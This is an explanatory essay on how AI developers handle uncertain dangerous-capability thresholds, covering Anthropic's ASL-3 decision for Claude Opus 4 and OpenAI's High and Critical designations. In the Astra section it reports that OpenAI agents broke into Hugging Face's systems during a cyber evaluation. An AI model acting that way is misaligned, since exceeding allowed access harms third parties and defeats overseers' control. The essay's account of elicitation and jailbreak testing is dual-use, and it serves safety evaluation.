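# Assuming an AI model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold instead of testing it to the limit

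## Capability thresholds, elicitation and the burden of proof

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. The ability may be helping someone build a biological weapon, helping with cyberattacks, or automating AI research. To protect against misuse of a deployed model, the developer can use classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. Other safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, compares the results with its thresholds and chooses safeguards to match. This is difficult when the tests don't show whether the model has crossed a threshold.

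METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, but only seven of those nine, all but Magic and xAI, said they intended to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

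### Ability as a stand-in for risk

People want to limit risk, meaning the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and other industries limit it directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. An AI equivalent might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

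Nobody can yet confidently check a model against a sentence like that. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, attributes this to the lack of historical data, the possibility of unprecedented failures, and the difficulty of modelling how people and institutions will use the technology. Training compute is easy to measure, and can even be forecast before training starts, but it is a loose guide to danger because better algorithms let smaller models do what once took larger ones.

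Testers can measure a model's abilities at least roughly, and those abilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which abilities would push risk past that point, and base their decisions on those abilities. In 2024 they found that developers had set capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. So a capability threshold marks the point at which a developer has agreed to act, but crossing it need not make a catastrophe likely, and a model below it may still be too risky.

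Most weapons thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. Measured uplift therefore depends on which tools are used for comparison. OpenAI compares against what was available in 2021. The novel-weapons threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents each new model from raising the level of capability that the next one must reach to cross the threshold.

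Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower and a higher threshold. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, but the 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apply to several fields, and the table summarizes the wording for biology and chemistry. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its successive sets of safeguards.

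| Threshold | Ability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (Anthropic, 2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 (Anthropic, 2025) | Substantially uplifts moderately resourced state programmes that have expert teams | ASL-4, then unspecified |
| CB-1 (Anthropic, 2026) | Gives people with basic training similar help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential | Protections at least equal to ASL-3 |
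| CB-2 (Anthropic, 2026) | Lets a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | The same strength of protection over a wider set of uses |
| High (OpenAI) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Safeguards before deployment, security controls during development |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | Safeguards during development as well, whatever the plans for release |

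### What a failed test leaves open

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do. The same model can fail a task on Monday and pass it on Friday because someone found a better way of asking, so a score means little without the effort behind it. That effort forms a rough ladder:

1. Plain prompting. Testers put the question and grade the answer. Even this takes some craft: they can ask the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), or sample many answers and keep the best one (best-of-N).
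2. Tools and scaffolding. Testers connect the model to search, code or specialist software, and wrap it in a program that splits a long job into steps, returns errors for correction, or sets several copies to work together.
3. A version without refusals. Developers train released models to decline dangerous requests, and on a score sheet a refusal can look just like incompetence. Testers use a version that never had this training, or train the refusals away.
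4. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task. Testers train the model further on the very thing they are worried about, as a thief with the weights could.

Upper-bound elicitation means pushing a model as far as a capable attacker could, including by fine-tuning it, to estimate the most it could do. Under-elicitation occurs when a test result understates the model's real ability because the testers did not draw it out.

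Any success shows that the model can do that task, but a failure shows only that the methods the testers tried did not work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, treats a capability claim made without the elicitation to support it as a claim about "a testing configuration". It cites an observation by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation.

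Testers can omit even basic elicitation techniques. In an October 2024 entry in its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting. The company believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, which may well be right for models of that period.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities depends on which attackers they are worried about. Anthropic's first policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and required a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with a general duty to match the efforts of likely adversaries, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not support a precise buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, quotes a similar promise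 from one developer to use fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools, with resources scaled to the attackers in each threat model. It gave the promise 75%. The developer had not said what resources it assumed those attackers to have, or how much compute it would spend on fine-tuning. Without those details, the promise could require very different amounts of testing, since realistic attackers include both a lone graduate student and a criminal group with a rented computing cluster.

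### Ruled out, ruled in, or neither

After a round of testing, the developer has shown that the model is below the threshold (ruled the threshold out), shown that it is above the threshold (ruled it in), or done neither.

Showing that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold is easy while models are weak, because testers can use an easier task that any dangerous model would be able to do. Anthropic did this for automated AI research under version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model that could not carry out a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours could not have reached the actual thresholds, so there was no need to test for them. Once a model passes the easier test, testers can no longer use that test to rule out the dangerous capability.

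Confirming that a model has crossed a weapons threshold is hard for a different reason. No responsible tester will have people try to build a weapon with the model's help, so testers use proxies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR describes, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark of laboratory biology. A model could do well on all of these and still not help a novice enough to complete the laboratory work. As models improve, some will probably fall in the wide range between failing an easy version of the task and being demonstrably dangerous.

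Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can last for months, as it has with automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its research thresholds, the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The threshold has since changed, but the doubt remains. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared its research threshold met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its rate of progress,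 according to a prospectus amendment quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In the system card for its newest model, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

A policy therefore has to state what happens when evaluations are inconclusive, or its wording will decide by default. Amazon's framework, in the passage that METR reproduces, has the company apply safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, this wording means that an inconclusive result triggers no additional safeguards, so the burden of proof falls on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. A company can instead put the burden on whoever thinks the model is safe. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still considered it an open question how to determine that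 a model has crossed a threshold.

### The rule in Anthropic's version 2.1

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy placed the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. When version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025, all of the company's models ran under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a baseline of ordinary misuse controls and security against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 safeguards were meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from non-state attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, and ASL-4 safeguards were to be stricter.

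A model went to full testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last one tested that way. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic improvement, or six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. An old model could therefore need a new test because people had learned to get more out of it.

Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. This "required showing" had four parts.

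The first was threat models. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential combinations of attacker, route and harm, and that none of the routes it left untested carried substantial risk. The second was evaluations. Anthropic had to provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, explain the results, and check that they were not caused by a badly designed test.

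The third criterion, on elicitation, was that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), and therefore had to test versions without safety mechanisms. The stated minimum was basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less, which reaches the third rung of the ladder. Anthropic would "consider" scaffolding, expert prompting and further fine-tuning to the extent that a realistic attacker had the resources for them. The text did not clearly require fine-tuning on the dangerous task, though the criterion as a whole could be read as implying it.

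The fourth part was forecasting, which required Anthropic to estimate informally whether more training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests. Anthropic wanted a safety margin because, in the months after a test, a customer could modify the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or a thief could do so with stolen weights. It conceded that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

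Most of this amounts to proving negatives: that no route was neglected, that the model has no hidden skill, and that no better method will soon appear. One serious gap is enough for the showing to fail. Under the policy, Anthropic would then "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would move the model to ASL-3 and use the same procedure for a follow-up assessment against the next threshold up.

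The burden of proof therefore moved to the higher threshold. If Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3, it no longer had to prove that the model was useless to a malicious science graduate, but to deploy under ASL-3 it had to prove that the model would not substantially uplift a state programme. This should be easier to prove as long as the model is much further from the higher threshold, but the proof rests on the same four parts and can fail in the same ways. If it had failed, Anthropic would have had no safeguards ready to apply, because it had not yet specified ASL-4.

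Anthropic wrote in footnote 9 that there could be "a substantial period" in which it chose to apply the safeguards because it could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. On that reading, assuming that a model had crossed a threshold could become normal practice for several models in a row.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed only a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 security measures had to stop, so the rule still applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 later that month. Version 3.0 replaced the text on 24 February 2026. The policy now relies on published Risk Reports and on what Anthropic calls a "strong argument" for safety.

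The problem that the old rule addressed remains. A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway (precautionary activation), as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Or it can try to find the most the model could do in the hands of a determined attacker (upper-bound elicitation) and decide based on the result.

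## How Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without settling whether it was needed

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 began with its tests of the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, that model was far enough below CBRN-3 to stay at ASL-2, but the results were mixed. People who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.1 times as high as people without it, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology exercise, where Anthropic would have treated a score below 50% as ruling CBRN-3 out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. The company saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

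After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted to be ready to apply the protections before its policy might require them, and it wanted to start early because it expected to revise them repeatedly. It also had a commercial reason to hurry. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company had pledged not to release certain models until it had measures to contain them. A model that crossed the threshold before those measures were ready would have had to wait. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo that the company did not want to affect customers while it was finishing the safeguards.

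Neither stated reason depends on how Opus 4 would perform in tests. Anthropic had already planned the safeguards when the results came in, and the results didn't justify dropping the plan. A developer with the same results but no classifiers in preparation would probably have found it much harder to respond the same way.

### The announcement in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes the ASL-3 measures as a "precautionary, provisional action". The company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed CBRN-3, but could not clearly rule it out. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but preferred to err towards caution if it could not rule out uplift to a novice terrorist.

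The main deployment measures were classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also added slower offline monitoring and a bounty for finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past both the model's training and the classifiers. Vetted organisations with legitimate scientific work could get exemptions. To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to meet a standard it had narrowed eight days earlier. For example, employees now needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

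Anthropic suggested that more testing might resolve the uncertainty. It wrote that determining models' status takes longer as they approach a threshold, and that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. If it concluded that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold, it might return to ASL-2.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic repeated its rule that a model needed stronger safeguards until the company had shown that the model was far enough below a threshold. It also wrote that its policy allowed it to deploy a model under a higher standard even if it wasn't sure the model needed one. If the rule applied to Opus 4, Anthropic had to keep ASL-3 until it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, whereas if it was only using the permission, it could have chosen ASL-2. The test results suggest that the rule applied, because Anthropic never claimed to have shown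 this for Opus 4.

### The trial of help with planning an attack

Almost all the public evidence on CBRN weapons concerned biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself and relied on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluated nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level findings, which the company does not publish. For biology, Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including versions without refusals. It gave the people making the decision the highest scores from any snapshot.

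The test closest to the threshold's wording was a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

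The control group scored 25% on average (± 13 points). Participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42% (± 11) and participants with Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13). Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. All participants, with or without a model, made critical errors.

Anthropic had judged that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out CBRN-3. That seems right given how small the groups were. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have meant an uplift of 2.86 times. The measured uplift also depends on grading. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Deloitte's updated rubric later reduced this to 1.53.

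The upper mark may have been impossible to reach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, the trial could not have measured more than a fourfold uplift, which is below the concerning level.

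Anthropic also gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the group with the model would have needed to score 105%. It may instead mean that group's score alone, which would match the 80% average that Anthropic chose as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities before it tested 3.7 Sonnet. In that case, Opus 4 was 17 points short.

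The odd arithmetic probably comes from how Anthropic set the marks. It derived the 2.8 and 5 from an analysis of what uplift would mean in a real-world trial, where people would also need laboratory skill, materials and persistence. To be conservative, it then applied similar marks to a written exercise, which it considered a much weaker proxy. This makes sense for ruling a model out, because a model that barely helps people write a plan is unlikely to help them carry one out.

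### The other tests for CBRN-3

Anthropic published marks for five further tests. One of them, the virology exercise, had two tasks, which the table shows separately.

| Test | Mark set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
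| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Knowledge of biological weapons, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory biology (LAB-Bench), four parts | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Not reached |

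On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level at which Anthropic had said it would rule CBRN-3 in. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold and wrote only that the higher scores on both tasks increased its concern. There is a case for not drawing that conclusion, since Anthropic counted the best of the model's five attempts and the task was done entirely on a computer. But a company that wanted to declare the threshold crossed could have cited this result.

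Several of the other tests no longer distinguished between the models, or did so unreliably. Even 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts on the virology questions, so Anthropic considered that test saturated. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, which scored 18 according to the Claude 4 card and 17 according to its own card. Anthropic put little trust in these scores because people had graded the answers by hand. It ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, so those results may understate what the models can do.

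Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the Claude models to test whether they could help an attacker with the difficult parts of weapons development. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, although it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not publish what they had seen, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight to give the remark.

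Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, although it found no strong evidence, at Anthropic or elsewhere, that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Existing tests showed only that the risk was plausible, partly because they barely covered hands-on skill and access to laboratories. Epoch AI also criticized developers for leaving out details that would be unlikely to help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores or how thoroughly they had tried to draw out the model's capabilities. Without these details, readers have to take the results largely on trust.

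Epoch AI considered Anthropic's account the most thorough of the eight. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven companies and lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial, although Epoch AI mentions an earlier text-based one for Meta's Llama 3.

Epoch AI also notes that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities, or to test too little for them, because safeguards create friction. This is less of a concern for Opus 4, where Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, than for Sonnet 4, where it decided that the existing ones were enough.

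### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic's advance decision covered only its most advanced new model, so it had to judge Sonnet 4 on that model's own results. Most of them resembled those of 3.7 Sonnet, which was already available under ASL-2. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 times was close to 3.7 Sonnet's regraded 1.53, and Deloitte's testers found Sonnet 4 similar to 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern".

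That is stronger than the published results support. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, and Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation of scores between 50% and 80%. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in mark of 80%, but a model has to score below 50% for the test to rule CBRN-3 out. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants in the planning trial had used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. It planned more testing, which it did not expect to change the decision.

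The decision still looks reasonable, because the trial and the expert testing supported the same conclusion. But the numerical thresholds alone do not explain why the two models were treated differently. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold for acceptable uplift and received ASL-3, while Sonnet 4 was above the 50% threshold for ruling out and did not. Anthropic made an overall judgement about each model, and the size of the improvement over 3.7 Sonnet seems to have been a major factor.

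### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic could assume that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, but it still had to rule out CBRN-4, the threshold for uplift to state programmes. It described its understanding of such threats as preliminary and used three kinds of evidence.

The first test was a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, a weak proxy for the creativity needed to design a novel weapon. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41, a difference within the margin of error. When Anthropic took the best of thirty answers to each question, Opus 4's score rose to 0.81. The company relied on the average, arguing that an attacker could not tell which of the thirty answers was correct. It did not treat the test as strong evidence, because if each model only has to score close to the last one, small increases can add up to a crossed threshold without anyone noticing.

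Anthropic also set six computational biology tasks, each with a threshold score below which the ability could be ruled out. The models scored clearly below the threshold on four tasks. Half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models exceeded it on one of the remaining two, and a substantial number did on the other. Anthropic discounted some high scores because the models could find answers in the published literature or already knew them from training, so those scores did not show that the models could analyse a novel pathogen.

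Finally, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help specialists devise new weapons. The expert found that it gave some uplift in at least one place, but was no better overall than a version of 3.7 Sonnet without refusals.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the threshold. The evidence is consistent with this, but much of it is evidence that Opus 4 had not improved on 3.7 Sonnet, which supports the conclusion only if 3.7 Sonnet was also far from the threshold.

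ASL-4 also had a threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic more easily ruled out that Opus 4 had crossed it. The model scored well below the cutoffs on most of the research tasks, and every researcher in an internal survey said it could not do the work of an entry-level colleague.

### What became of the provisional status

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) places the model under ASL-3, again as a precaution, and refers readers to the Claude 4 card for the reasons. Because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 in the policy's sense, Anthropic did not have to repeat the full assessment. It voluntarily ran some automated tests but did not make another full attempt to settle whether either model needed ASL-3.

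Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (5 September 2025) repeated that the company could not confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic had so far applied the ASL-3 classifiers only to the Opus 4 family. The paper also described a small laboratory trial from 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier to novices than many experts believe. The trial was too small and its protocols too simple to settle the matter, and Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

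When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating the model. Neither document, more than three months later, contains a final determination. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and replaced the CBRN-3 threshold with CB-1, so a determination under the old threshold would now change little.

Anthropic has since assumed that less capable models have also crossed the lower threshold. In September 2026 it released Claude Opus 5.5 with ASL-3 protections, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", according to the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 the same way and gives them the chemical and biological protections it had used for Claude Opus 5. In 2025 Anthropic had not applied ASL-3 to Sonnet 4 because it was clearly weaker than Opus 4, but it did not exempt Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 for being weaker than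 Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is a small model built for speed, and because it was not at the frontier, Anthropic tested its chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, without experts or human participants.

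## How OpenAI and Google have handled thresholds they could not rule out

OpenAI made the same kind of decision about ChatGPT agent, which it launched on 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The agent could research a question over many steps, operate a web browser and run code. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but still treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry.

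OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to High and that the agent was a little better. Several gains that might each look minor could together push a model past the threshold. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested Opus 4 against CBRN-4.

### What OpenAI knew about ChatGPT agent

The written tests mostly did not distinguish the agent from older models. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tested scored above the 63% expected of a strong individual expert but below the 80% that experts reach by consensus. On a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, a version of the agent without refusals scored highest, but still below the median expert.

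SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found the agent roughly equal to OpenAI's earlier model o3, except on tasks that required searching and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on the full test. During two other tests, the product seemed to change. The agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. This looks like accidental under-elicitation, since nothing suggests that the underlying model had got worse.

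OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent made mistakes that could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

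The one controlled study did use novices. The plan was to get most of the evidence from contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, after a trial run with experienced testers who had no biosafety training. Participants took two one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They had search engines but no language model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other.

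| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 responses) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 responses) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 responses) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 responses) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It found no evidence that the agent's effect was larger than that (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). A nonsignificant result doesn't usually show that an effect is small, but these p-values are so close to 1 that the reverse test, of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, would give roughly 0.05 and 0.01. So the study is fair evidence against a large effect, although a moderate one remains possible, especially for abrin.

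I think the more serious limitation is the version of the agent that participants used.

The novices in OpenAI's study used a pre-release version of the public product. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, that interface already included safety training and early versions of the filters, and OpenAI lists the novice study among its tests of safeguards. The lack of improvement could therefore mean that the model couldn't help much or that it refused to. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trial, so its result is better evidence of the model's ability.

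OpenAI's safeguards resembled those of ASL-3. It trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or an attack. A classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a second model checked them and blocked dangerous answers. OpenAI also scanned for suspicious accounts, which it could ban or, in extreme cases, report to the police. It opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks, planned a less restricted version for vetted scientists, and protected the model's weights with access controls and monitoring. These measures went further than the threshold required because OpenAI also wanted to stop experts from using the agent to make or modify known threats.

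Three weeks later OpenAI gave the same label to the reasoning model in GPT-5, on weaker grounds. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the model was still only on the cusp of High, and that OpenAI was applying the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates. SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, which had not carried the label. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on SecureBio's virology test and o3 scored 42.0%. On a test about human pathogens, GPT-5 scored 53.7% and o3 scored 58.3%.

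Those results also show that a version without refusals is not always the strongest. On the human pathogens test, the version of GPT-5 without refusals scored 42.9%, almost eleven points below the ordinary version. The ordinary version rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could do little to raise the score, and the extra training may have reduced the model's skill. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do.

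### GPT-5.3-Codex and the limits of a passing score

On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had described its predecessor, the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable but short of the High threshold, and had expected models to cross it soon.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company turned this into tests. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one test for each:

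- professional capture-the-flag contests, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string;
- CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, to measure consistency;
- a "cyber range", an imitation network in which the model has to complete an attack with many steps.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI called the pass marks "canary thresholds" and regards passing them all as necessary but not sufficient for High. It therefore concluded that it could no longer rule High out for GPT-5.3-Codex.

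OpenAI would have needed evidence from more realistic attacks to reach a firm finding. Capture-the-flag contests follow attack paths written in advance, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The simulated networks had no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder, and they were tidier than real networks.

The new model also showed little or no improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the three tests, matching it on capture-the-flag and scoring 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, so a modest gain may have been enough to change the classification.

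The public could easily miss this uncertainty. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune also quoted OpenAI's launch post, which said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. The safeguards were the same under either description: safety training, automated monitoring, vetted access to advanced functions, and enforcement that used intelligence about attackers.

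### How Astra went from uncertain to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

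On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing.

The consequences went further for Astra than for the earlier models, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and monitored all its work as an agent, including during training. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

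Part of this would probably have happened without the threshold. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in response, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

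On 1 September, after less than four weeks of uncertainty, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model met the Critical threshold.

The benchmark results did not settle the matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. But Astra had probably learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case where the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days.

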